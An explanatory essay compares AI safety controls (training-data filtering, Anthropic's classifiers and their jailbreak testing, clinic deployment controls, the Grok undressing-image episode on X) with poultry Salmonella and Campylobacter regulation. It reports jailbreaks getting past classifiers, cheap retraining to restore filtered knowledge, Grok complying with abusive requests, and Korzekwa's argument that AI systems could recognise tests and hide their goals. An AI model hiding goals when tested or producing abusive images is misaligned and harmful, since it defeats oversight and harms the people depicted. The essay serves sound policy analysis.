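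Filtering is less durable against someone who tries to restore the removed knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected only by later safety training. Yet Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that this much training would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be the larger obstacle. The harmless research material they used, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. The protection therefore depends largely on how scarce the removed information is, which the developer does not control.

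Maiwald and colleagues tested the same safeguard on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of amino acids in proteins. Biologists usually release such models with open weights, and the developers of two well-known ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have already left some viral data out of training. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. Most of the loss was in one viral family, the retroviruses, and several other families showed little or no clear loss. Restoring the largest model's performance cost at most about $80 in computing.

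A newer method is meant to make the missing knowledge harder to learn later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, again used medicine as the stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. With about a billion parameters, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone. The advantage grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, with little loss of general ability.

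Even after a twentyfold increase, the amount of retraining needed is still fairly small. Two million tokens is about a hundredth of one per cent of the original training, which used about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20 billion in total. This comparison probably understates the protection somewhat, because performance on medical test questions recovered more slowly than the prediction of medical text. But these are research models, and nobody has shown that the method makes a large model prohibitively expensive to restore.

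Denmark kept Salmonella out of its broilers by continuing to test, so inspectors could act whenever the infection came back. A developer filters the training data once, and will probably never find out if someone restores the missing knowledge to a downloaded copy of the model.

### Screening on the developer's servers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best-documented example of screening by a developer. Their "constitution" is a written list of rules for what content is allowed. The company uses it to generate artificial examples of harmless and harmful exchanges, then trains the classifiers on them. The published versions target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

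Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, from 86 to 4.4 per cent. However, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version also added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

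*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage check that reduces both extra computing and false refusals. The first stage checks every exchange with a detector that needs very little computing because it reuses calculations the model has already made. It passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a classifier that needs more computing and examines the request and the answer together. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1 per cent. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries. Some of those may have been dangerous, so the rate of false refusals could be a little lower.

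The headline fall in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, exaggerates what the new design achieved. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier type of system for comparison, it refused only 0.073 per cent of real traffic. The saving in computing is more impressive, since the new system needed less than a twentieth as much as the rebuilt one.

The evidence on security is good but weaker than the number of tests suggests. Testers spent over 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to get dangerous answers. They found one serious weakness, a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No method worked on all eight. Earlier testing of the rebuilt older system found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. That rate would produce about four in 198,000, so luck could explain part of the difference. An intermediate design also held up in the paid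 testing programme, but expert testers outside the programme found methods that worked universally, using substantial effort and automated tools.

A classifier also protects only the traffic that passes through it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). The gap lasted eleven months and involved about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal use had disabled the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have blocked. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model and had staff read the most worrying ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

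Nobody could have switched off a filter on the training data in this way, because the model would never have learned what the filter removed. But a developer can update a classifier in response to a new attack without retraining the model. Poultry has no real counterpart to this control, because a breeding company no longer sees its chicks after selling them, whereas a developer that hosts its own model can inspect every exchange with users at the end of the supply chain.

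### Dangerous knowledge is often useful

Eradicating Salmonella costs farmers money but removes nothing that customers want, whereas an AI developer may have to remove something its customers do want. The experiments with medicine show this conflict clearly because they treat medical knowledge as the hazard. The clinic could hardly use a base model whose training data had been filtered to remove that knowledge.

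Real filters have narrower targets, but knowledge about weapons overlaps with ordinary science. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly harmed performance in chemistry and biology. Glarou and Jaggi's models also lost some ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, even though the researchers were trying to preserve it. Unlike a country, which can aim to eliminate Salmonella entirely, a developer has to decide how much useful biology it is willing to give up.

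Offering two versions might reduce the conflict. Maiwald and colleagues describe training methods that confine dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model, so that a developer can remove that part for the public and keep it for trusted users. For models on a developer's own servers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users connect the filtered model to a database of sensitive material. Either method would let a vaccine researcher keep abilities that most people don't need. But someone would have to decide whom to trust and keep checking, which is some of the work that filtering was supposed to avoid.

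Filtering also raises a political objection. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that the same filters can suppress any information a developer or government dislikes. It adds that someone who manipulates public data can influence other models trained on it without their developers knowing. Shared training data can thus spread a problem between unrelated models, much as a contaminated feed mill can infect farms that buy chicks from different hatcheries. Salmonella control raises no comparable worry about censorship, because everyone agrees on what inspectors should remove.

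### Testing an open range of behaviour

Inspectors testing for Salmonella are looking for a defined organism, and they can calculate how likely a given number of random samples is to include a carrier. Developers can't do the same for a model, because there is no complete list of requests to sample from and an attacker will look for requests that work instead of choosing at random. The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's classifiers are useful evidence, but they don't measure the chance that the next attacker will succeed.

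It can also be hard to define what the test should find. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of detecting dangerous documents. The one that scored best on artificial documents failed when they added it to their filter for real training text, and the resulting model contained slightly more knowledge about weapons than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect the artificial documents differed too much from real ones. Laboratories that grow Salmonella from droppings can also miss infections, but they don't have to decide what counts as Salmonella.

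Some behaviour may also appear only outside the test. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) describes a simulation of evolving digital organisms in which a researcher wanted to eliminate those that reproduced faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment, but the organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stop reproducing there. Korzekwa argued that AI systems with goals of their own would have a reason to hide them in a similar way. An infected hen may also escape detection if she is not shedding bacteria that day, but she does not recognise the test and change her behaviour to pass it. Korzekwa also warned that an advanced AI system could cause harm during development, before any decision about release.

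Even an accurate test of a model's abilities leaves out much of what determines harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts developers' evaluations with traditional safety engineering, which judges a product where it is used. A humanoid robot needs limits on its force if it works among frail people in a care home, while in a factory the most important safeguard for the same robot may be a way to disable it before maintenance. Similarly, a developer that tests whether its model invents facts in medical summaries still can't easily tell whether a clinic's doctors will open the full notes and catch the errors.

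### Users who want the harm

Even careless cooks do not want Salmonella to survive, but some AI users want the dangerous answer and will try again when a safeguard stops them. A partly effective safeguard is therefore worth less against these users than it is in a kitchen. Killing 99 per cent of the bacteria on a piece of chicken makes the person who eats it much safer. But a user whose attempts are each blocked 99 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once in a hundred tries, if the attempts are independent. Developers can reduce that chance by suspending suspicious accounts, but only if they can see the attempts.

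The comparison with poultry works better for accidental faults. If the clinic's base model produces a record of an allergy the patient doesn't have, nobody wanted the error, and halving the rate of such errors should roughly halve the number that reach doctors. But filtering, the control that most resembles eradication, is least suited to these faults. It works on specialised knowledge, where the hazard may be useful and users may actively seek it. For accidental faults, developers have to rely on further training and testing, and they have no equivalent of a clean breeding flock.

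### Who checks the developer

Outsiders can't easily verify how well any of these controls work. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) observes that verification falls largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire to test the finished product. Developers have reasons not to test too thoroughly, like the Polish poultry producers whose own tests found far less Salmonella than official inspectors did.

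Outside groups do some testing. Cunningham and colleagues thank government AI institutes in Britain and the United States, and the research organisation FAR.AI, for attacking various versions of their system. These tests can find weaknesses in a safeguard but may not reveal that the company has forgotten to switch it on somewhere. In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms, where the classifiers were off at the time. The company has since revised the rating to low and said the discovery made similar unknown gaps more likely.

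Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the mistake, and The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic also gave one of its own models access to internal documents and messages to review the August report. The 24-minute review produced some pointed criticisms, including that one section was too reassuring. This was an interesting experiment, but it was not an independent inspection. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of the reports but had not done so when the August report came out. An auditor with access to the company's systems could check which traffic passes through the classifiers, which testing the finished model would not show.

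### Open-weight models as uninspected imports

Sweden can require Salmonella tests on fresh meat before it crosses the border, but nobody inspects open-weight models in this way. A user in any country can download one, and a developer with stricter controls elsewhere cannot prevent it. Later modification can also weaken a model's safeguards, intentionally or not.

Unlike imported chicken, which can be eaten only once, a downloaded model remains usable indefinitely, and its owner can pass on any number of copies. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six to twelve months. If that is right, keeping a dangerous ability behind one company's classifiers may give others some time to prepare, but it won't keep the ability out of circulation for long. The same researchers stress that open models let outsiders study how the models work and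 keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A general ban on open models would sacrifice those benefits.

Filtering is the most useful of the four controls here, because its effect stays in the model wherever it runs and doesn't depend on the developer's servers. But it protects only the filtered model and those built from it, just as clearing Salmonella from Denmark's broilers did nothing about Salmonella in its eggs. Each developer that publishes its model's parameters would have to filter its own training data, because users who want the missing knowledge could otherwise choose an unfiltered model.

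## Controls in the slaughterhouse

Campylobacter, another bacterium that people catch from chicken, makes more Europeans ill than Salmonella does. Clearing it from breeding flocks would do little good, because broilers mostly pick it up on the growing farm. New Zealand and Iceland reduced illness from it largely by changing what happened to the birds at slaughter and afterwards. The United States relies on slaughterhouses to control Salmonella, with less success. Its plants have lowered the share of chicken that tests positive, but the national illness rate has hardly changed.

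### Why clean breeding birds don't stop Campylobacter

Campylobacter lives in the guts of chickens and causes diarrhoea, fever and stomach cramps in people. EFSA and ECDC reported 168,396 confirmed human cases in the EU in 2024, more than twice the number for Salmonella, but fewer deaths (76 compared with 116). The rate rose from 49.4 cases per 100,000 people in 2023 to 55.3 in 2024.

Chicks almost always hatch free of Campylobacter, even if their parents carry it. A flock usually becomes infected when it is at least two or three weeks old, from boots, flies, rodents, dirty water or livestock nearby. The bacterium then spreads through nearly the whole house within days. Denmark could protect millions of broilers from Salmonella by testing a small number of breeding birds, but this approach doesn't suit Campylobacter because each poultry house can be infected separately. Even a small producer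 like Norway raises about 4,000 broiler flocks a year.

Farm hygiene still helps. In 2024, five EU countries found the main species of Campylobacter in more than 53 per cent of their broiler samples, while Estonia, Finland and Sweden found it in less than 8.5 per cent. EFSA and ECDC attribute such differences partly to geography and partly to how well farms keep infection out. But Sweden, which found no Salmonella in its broiler flocks that year, had 5,440 human Campylobacter cases, more than three times its number of human Salmonella cases. Some of the Campylobacter patients will have caught it abroad or from something other than chicken.

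The number of bacteria in a bird's gut matters because slaughter spreads them. Plucking machines squeeze droppings onto the skin, and the equipment that removes the guts sometimes tears them. EFSA estimated in 2020 that a thousandfold reduction in the Campylobacter in broilers' guts would lower the risk from their meat by 58 per cent. Even then, much of the risk would be left for slaughterhouses to control.

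The EU has therefore set its Campylobacter limit at the slaughterhouse. In 2024, no more than 15 of every 50 neck skin samples could have over 1,000 CFU per gram, and a plant with more than 15 had to correct its procedures. The permitted number fell to 10 at the start of 2025. In 2024, 24.3 per cent of official samples had over 1,000 CFU per gram. EFSA and ECDC warn that slaughterhouse measures alone may not be enough where many flocks are infected.

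### New Zealand's targets and Iceland's freezers

New Zealand's rate of Campylobacter infection in people had been rising since the 1980s and peaked in 2006. Regulators and poultry companies began tightening controls in 2007, and in 2008 the government set mandatory targets for the amount of Campylobacter on carcasses at the end of processing. *Marked Campylobacteriosis Decline after Interventions Aimed at Poultry, New Zealand* (Sears et al., 2011) found that reported cases fell 54 per cent, from an average of 353.8 per 100,000 people in 2002–06 to 161.5 in 2008.

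Evidence this good is unusual for a national programme. Hospital admissions fell as well, so the drop wasn't just a change in reporting. The researchers compared the genetic types of bacteria in patients with those in animals and the environment, and estimated that cases from poultry had fallen by roughly three-quarters. A natural decline could explain some of this, but it would have had to start just as the controls came in, after a rise of more than two decades. New Zealand's rate was still almost three times the EU's in 2024, although differences in reporting make that comparison rough.

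From 2000, Icelandic producers tested flocks for Campylobacter on the farm before slaughter and froze the meat from infected ones, which kills many of the bacteria but not all. Frozen chicken sells for less than fresh, so farmers had a reason to keep their flocks clean. Infections caught within Iceland fell from 116 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 33 in 2000, according to Stern and colleagues (2003) in *Campylobacter spp. in Icelandic poultry operations and human disease*. They credit freezing, public education, better farm hygiene and possibly the weather, so the effect of freezing alone is unknown. The improvement has lasted. Iceland's rate in 2024 was 34.4 per 100,000, including people infected abroad.

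The stage at which a hazard enters the chain limits where anyone can stop it. Campylobacter enters so late that a breeding company can do almost nothing about it, just as a model developer can do little about a summariser that fetches the wrong patient's record. Iceland's policy also shows that an early test can be useful even when early removal fails, because the people downstream learn which batches need extra treatment.

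### Inside an American poultry plant

Since the late 1990s, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) has required each American plant to have a hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) plan. The plant lists the hazards that are reasonably likely to occur and chooses the steps at which it can control them. For each of these steps, it sets a measurable limit, such as a minimum strength for an acid wash, then monitors the step and takes corrective action when the step misses the limit.

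Chilling, one of the most important steps, brings a carcass from body temperature to a few degrees above freezing, which stops Salmonella from multiplying. Most large American plants chill carcasses in tanks of cold water. The water rinses off some bacteria but can also carry them from one bird to the next, so plants add an antimicrobial, often peroxyacetic acid.

*Validating the Efficacy of Peracetic Acid as an Antimicrobial in Poultry Chillers* (Bauermeister and colleagues, 2008) reports a test of this acid in a commercial plant. The acid reduced the number of carcasses that tested positive for Salmonella by 92 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for chlorine. For Campylobacter, the reductions were 43 per cent with the acid and 13 per cent with chlorine. *IPSF*, an article on The Poultry Site about research into the acid, reports that its effect depends on the temperature, the type of Salmonella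 and the concentration of bacteria.

A wash can greatly reduce the share of positive tests and still leave the worst carcasses contaminated. Suppose it kills 99 per cent of the bacteria on every bird. A carcass that starts with 50 bacteria will probably end up with none, but one that starts with 100,000 will still have about 1,000. Bacteria in skin folds and feather follicles are also harder to reach. Cutting and grinding then spread the surviving bacteria to other meat.

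### Grading plants by positive samples

FSIS checks the result by taking its own samples and grading each plant on the share that contain Salmonella. FSIS set these limits for a moving window of 52 weeks:

| Product | Positive samples allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken carcasses | 5 of 51 | 9.8% |
| Chicken parts | 8 of 52 | 15.4% |
| Ground chicken | 13 of 52 | 25.0% |
| Turkey carcasses | 4 of 56 | 7.1% |
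| Ground turkey | 7 of 52 | 13.5% |

A plant is in category 1 if its share of positive samples is no more than half the limit, category 2 if it is between half the limit and the limit, and category 3 if it is over the limit. FSIS publishes the categories. A plant over the limit gets more sampling and a review of its safety system. Since a 2001 court ruling, however, FSIS has not been able to close a plant by suspending inspection solely because the plant exceeded the limit.

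Marler (2026) reports in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is* that the share of chicken samples testing positive fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021. But confirmed Salmonella infections from all sources rose from 15.0 per 100,000 people in 2006–08 to 17.1 in 2019, and FSIS acknowledges that its standards have had no observable effect on illness.

One likely reason is that the standards count a sample with one live bacterium the same as one with thousands. They also treat all types of Salmonella alike, although some are far more likely to make people ill. A plant can therefore improve its grade by cleaning up lightly contaminated meat that was unlikely to make anyone ill.

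However, the national illness rate is an insensitive measure of a poultry policy. FSIS attributes only about 17 per cent of domestic foodborne Salmonella cases to chicken, so even halving those cases would lower the foodborne total by less than 9 per cent. A more specific measure, chicken's share of Salmonella outbreaks, stayed about the same from 1998 to 2017, but the data end just as the biggest fall in contamination began. The pandemic then disrupted illness reporting. The American data provide little evidence that the standards prevented much illness, but they don't rule out a modest benefit.

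### The framework of 2024

FSIS published a draft plan in October 2022 that would have moved some control upstream. Its first part would have required testing every flock for Salmonella before it entered the slaughterhouse, with a maximum level for incoming birds. Small producers called this an overwhelming burden, and FSIS concluded that the research did not support a threshold at that point. The agency's formal proposal, published in August 2024, replaced this part with a promise of updated guidance for farms.

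Under the remaining parts, plants would have had to sample carcasses early on the line and again after chilling, and use statistics to detect when their process was getting worse. FSIS would also have declared some finished raw poultry products adulterated, making them illegal to sell.

Under the proposal in the Federal Register, the meat would have counted as adulterated only if it contained both at least 10 CFU per gram of Salmonella of any type and a detectable amount of a listed type, although CIDRAP described these two tests as alternatives. The listed types were Enteritidis, Typhimurium and a close variant of Typhimurium for chicken, and Hadar, Typhimurium and Muenchen for ground turkey. A plant could therefore still have sold chicken with 50 CFU per gram of Infantis, or with 5 of Enteritidis. FSIS planned to review the lists at least every three to five years.

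The agency received 7,089 comments, of which 1,415 were unique letters and most of the rest came from organised campaigns. It withdrew the proposal on 25 April 2025. In the Federal Register notice, it gave little explanation beyond saying that the comments raised important issues that needed more thought. The Department of Agriculture was blunter, citing "significant financial and operational burdens" on businesses and consumers in a statement to CIDRAP. A month earlier, the administration had abolished the scientific committee that advised FSIS on the framework.

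*FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework* (Super, 2025) lists five objections from the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association. The council called the framework legally unsound and based on misread science, and predicted that it would waste food, raise costs and do nothing meaningful for public health.

The objections about waste and cost look weak beside FSIS's own estimates. The agency expected the industry to lose about $1.5 million a year in product value. It estimated the total cost at $16.4 million a year, most of it for holding meat while plants waited for test results. That is less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 9.4 billion broilers raised each year. The industry may well have expected more lots to fail than FSIS did.

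The objection about public health is much stronger. FSIS valued the chicken-related illnesses that the rule would prevent at $4.35 million a year, with a range of $90,000 to $15 million. It also cited an estimate that Salmonella from chicken costs the country $2.8 billion a year. The two figures come from different methods, but they suggest that the rule would have removed well under 1 per cent of the harm. Much of the reason is probably that few lots would have met both of the rule's conditions, which is also an argument for a stricter rule.

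The withdrawal dismayed consumer groups. Brian Ronholm of Consumer Reports pointed to the many plants with high levels of contamination, and Sarah Sorscher of the Center for Science in the Public Interest said shipping more Salmonella was certain to make Americans sicker. Her claim goes further than the evidence, because the existing standards stayed in place and FSIS expected only a small benefit from the withdrawn ones.

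The council also argues that chicken has become much safer per pound, because people eat 48 per cent more of it than they did 28 years ago. If chicken caused the same number of illnesses now as it did then, illnesses per pound would have fallen by about a third. That would be a real improvement in the product, but it would not have reduced the number of people falling ill.

### The pilot of 2026

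Henderson's *Support for USDA-FSIS' Withdrawn Regulatory Framework for Salmonella in Poultry* (2026) reports that some speakers at a public meeting in January 2026 still supported the framework. FSIS chose a voluntary approach instead and announced a pilot project on 26 June. A plant can join by "biomapping", which means measuring Salmonella at several points along the line to see where the level rises and falls, or by adding a validated control point for Salmonella to its hazard-control plan. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) explains that validation requires scientific evidence that the step works under stated conditions and a demonstration that the plant can meet those conditions.

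In return, FSIS will consider letting plants do some of their required sampling less often. It also plans to test judging plants over as little as 13 weeks instead of 52, according to NCC Washington Report's *FSIS launches Salmonella biomapping pilot for poultry processing establishments* (2026). A shorter window reveals new problems sooner and lets a plant that has fixed an old problem clear its record sooner.

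However, fewer samples give a less reliable grade. If 20 per cent of a plant's chicken carcasses are positive, about twice the limit, the plant has about a 4 per cent chance of passing with 51 samples. With 13 samples and the same limit, which would allow one positive, its chance rises to 23 per cent. A good plant with a true rate of 5 per cent would also fail more often, about 14 per cent of the time instead of 4 per cent.

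The National Chicken Council welcomed the pilot. Bill Marler, a lawyer whose firm petitioned FSIS in 2020 to ban 31 types of Salmonella from meat and poultry, thinks the pilot gives the industry lighter oversight in exchange for data the agency may never use. He adds that FSIS may stop publishing participating plants' categories. Marler is not neutral, but he has a good point about the measurements, because a regulator would need the bacteria's counts and types to enforce a limit like the one FSIS withdrew. Biomapping could also show which steps in a plant work, which the old pass-or-fail samples could not. As of early December 2026, FSIS had not committed to a new limit.

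### Who takes the sample

The pilot will rely heavily on plants' own measurements, although federal inspectors will check the data. European experience suggests they should check carefully. EU slaughterhouses test their own carcasses, and in many countries officials take separate samples from the same kinds of product. Where EFSA and ECDC could compare the two in 2024, officials found much more contamination than the slaughterhouses did.

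| Samples from broiler carcasses, 2024 | Official samples | Companies' own samples |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 CFU of Campylobacter per gram (11 countries) | 26.0% | 14.7% |
| Any Salmonella (9 countries) | 18.7% | 4.9% |

In some countries, the gap between company and official results is too large to be due to chance. Greek companies found no Salmonella in 12,669 samples, while officials found it in 34 of 110. In Cyprus, companies found it in 2.8 per cent of samples and officials in 55.9 per cent.

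The Campylobacter gap seems unlikely to come mostly from inspectors visiting the worst plants, because EU rules call for random official samples at each slaughterhouse and the comparison excludes samples taken on suspicion. Sample handling may explain more. Campylobacter dies fairly easily outside the gut, so a sample that takes too long to reach the laboratory can look cleaner than the carcass did. EFSA and ECDC want checks on whether samples are managed properly. Companies can also choose a favourable moment to sample, such as the start of a shift, when the equipment is clean.

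Dishonesty is also possible, but the Polish results complicate that explanation. Polish companies found excessive Campylobacter in 34.0 per cent of their samples, while officials found it in only 9.5 per cent. Latvia had a smaller gap in the same direction. Yet Polish producers' Salmonella tests on farms found far less than official tests did. The difference in consequences may matter, since a positive Salmonella test can mean that a farmer loses the flock, whereas a high Campylobacter count only obliges a slaughterhouse to improve its procedures.

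Regulators can't easily replace the companies' tests. In the eleven countries with Campylobacter data from both companies and officials, the companies took nearly four times as many samples. But a regulator could take a few samples alongside the company's at each plant, from the same birds on the same day, and send them to a separate laboratory. If the two sets of results differed widely, the regulator would know not to trust that plant's figures.

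## What deployers can control

A clinic that uses an AI summariser decides which records the summariser can read, what it may do without permission and who checks the results, though the clinic can't retrain the underlying model. Those decisions matter most for hazards that depend on the setting. They also matter more as companies give AI systems tools to act with, because the deployer chooses the tools. Deployers have much less power over faults that arise earlier in the supply chain, which they often can't see.

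### Controls in the clinic

Unlike a developer that sells access to thousands of firms, the clinic knows its users personally and knows that the doctors have ten minutes for each patient, that temporary staff cover August, and that half the older notes are scans of handwriting.

The clinic also decides what counts as an error. A heart clinic may prefer a summary that leaves out a childhood ear infection, but a hearing clinic would consider that a serious omission. The same summary could be right for one clinic and wrong for the other, so nobody could judge it by testing the model alone.

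Limiting what the tool can access is often the cheapest control. If it can open only the records of patients with an appointment that day, a faulty search can't bring up most other patients' records. Read-only access keeps an allergy the tool invents in one summary and out of the permanent record, where the next doctor would take it for a fact.

The clinic can also ask its software supplier for a filter that suits the setting, such as one that holds back any summary naming a drug the notes don't mention. The model's developer couldn't impose this rule on every user, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for alternatives to a drug wants names that weren't in the question. The filter would catch an invented prescription but miss an omitted one. For allergies, it would be safer to copy the list straight from the record.

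Before relying on the tool, the clinic can run it on old cases and have doctors compare the summaries with the full notes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives an older example of why local testing matters. Epic, a medical records software company, sold a sepsis prediction tool that had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

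A local test needs to be fairly large to detect rare errors, just as inspectors must sample many flocks to detect a rare infection. Even if doctors check 300 summaries and find no serious error, the true rate could be just under 1 per cent, which would mean nearly one serious error a day in a clinic that sees 100 patients daily.

Human review can catch some of these errors. For example, the clinic might require a doctor to approve each summary before it goes to another hospital. How much this helps depends on how carefully reviewers check, and Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that reviewers will start to approve the AI's suggestions without checking them.

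Logging helps after something has gone wrong. If the clinic keeps each summary with the model version that produced it and any correction the doctor made, it can work out which other patients the same fault may have affected. The log contains sensitive medical information, so the clinic has to protect it.

Finally, somebody at the clinic needs the authority to switch the tool off, and the doctors need to be able to work without it. Working without it gets harder over time. A clinic that has shortened its appointments because the summaries save reading time can't switch the tool off without cancelling some of those appointments.

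### Is safety a property of the model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety work belongs outside the model because, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only a request to finish an urgent task, and the model never sees the harmful web page behind the link. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

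An attacker can also withhold context from the model. A propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly in the places where attackers use the output. For instance, email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email.

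This is a good argument for downstream controls, but not necessarily for controls by deployers. A criminal who runs a downloaded model is the deployer, and the email scanner belongs to a company that had no part in the AI product.

The essay is mostly about deliberate misuse, and it acknowledges that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. It also acknowledges that studying models makes sense when the danger is people relying on wrong answers, which is the clinic's main problem.

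Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Later evidence supports this. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models lost specialised knowledge related to biological weapons with no noticeable loss of general knowledge. Developers therefore have an alternative to making a model refuse all help with bioengineering, which Narayanan and Kapoor had argued was the only way to ensure that it didn't assist bioterrorists. A filtered model might still help with ordinary laboratory work, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider the harder part of making such a weapon. *Position* argues for combining controls on the training data, the model and the finished system, because each fails differently when used alone.

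Which side is right depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | What makes it harmful | Where controls work best |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children | The content itself | The model, backed by filters in every product |
| Specialised knowledge about weapons | Mostly the content | Training data and the developer's classifiers |
| A persuasive email | The link and the sender's purpose | Email scanners and monitoring of accounts |
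| An invented allergy in a summary | The model's error and a doctor's reliance on it | Both the model and the clinic |
| A summary of the wrong patient's record | The connection to the records | The product and the clinic |

By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were describing alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended, as only one of many defences (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want protections that don't depend on every model being safe.

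Resilience is most useful when there is time to act between the output and the harm, as when a scanner can stop an email. It helps less once a fake nude photograph of someone is public. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that society invests too little in resilience because a few parties bear the cost of benefits that are widely shared.

### Grok and the photographs on X

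Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which Elon Musk controls along with the social network X. X users can address Grok in a public thread, and it replies in the same thread. xAI introduced image editing in December 2025, and users soon began asking Grok to undress people in real photographs.

The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 41 per cent were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, used a broader measure and estimated that 65 per cent were sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the centre based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images, and that the sexualised total included an estimated 23,000 images of children.

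The way X deployed the model made the harm much worse. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain that an abuser used to have to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, the photographs were often already there, and Grok published the result as a reply. In a private app, the same model could have made the same picture but wouldn't have posted it in public.

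On 14 January 2026, X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW reports that the block applied to all users and that X also restricted some image generation by location. According to TechSpot, X also limited the account's image tools to paying subscribers, but users could reportedly get round the new block easily. The separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in pictures, which suggests that X had changed the product and left the underlying model much as it was.

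Product changes can be quick, and this one came about three weeks after the surge of images began. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, had opened an investigation on 12 January. It welcomed X's announcement but kept the investigation open.

To measure how much abuse remained, Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations between 19 February and 27 March. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. In 1,526 of these, or about 3 per cent, a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. In 57 cases the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so some of those may have been consensual.

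The difference between 65 per cent and 3 is not a reliable measure of how much X reduced the abuse, because the earlier estimate counted sexualised images more broadly and Fontana and colleagues have no data from before the restrictions. Their study shows only that the fix was incomplete. Many users asked for edits that might look harmless in isolation, such as opening two shirt buttons or changing a pose, and three-quarters of the abusive conversations combined at least two kinds of edit. A filter has to analyse the photograph and the whole conversation to recognise these requests, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about context.

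The study also gives a rough idea of what a stricter filter could do. The researchers had an open-weight model compare each request with the image that Grok returned. It flagged 2,643 conversations, of which a human reviewer confirmed 1,526 as abuse. If X had withheld every flagged image, it would have stopped all the confirmed cases and unnecessarily blocked about 1,100 others, or roughly 2 per cent of the remaining conversations. Some abuse would still have got through. When the researchers checked 200 conversations, they found one case of abuse among the 100 that the model hadn't flagged. At that rate, the model would have missed several hundred cases overall, although one case is very thin evidence.

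X could also have acted against accounts. Nine users were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users for more than half. If the limit to paying subscribers was still in force, X had payment details for all these users. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it's easier to detect misuse from an account's history than from a single request, and these figures fit that argument. Some users would have opened new accounts, but paying for each one would have slowed them down.

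Victims can't count on getting the images removed by reporting them. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier audit of X in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals within three weeks, while copyright complaints led to fast removals. X evidently could remove images quickly but didn't do so when they were reported as non-consensual.

Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In October, Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok and began deciding whether X had met its legal duties. The European Commission is also investigating. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has.

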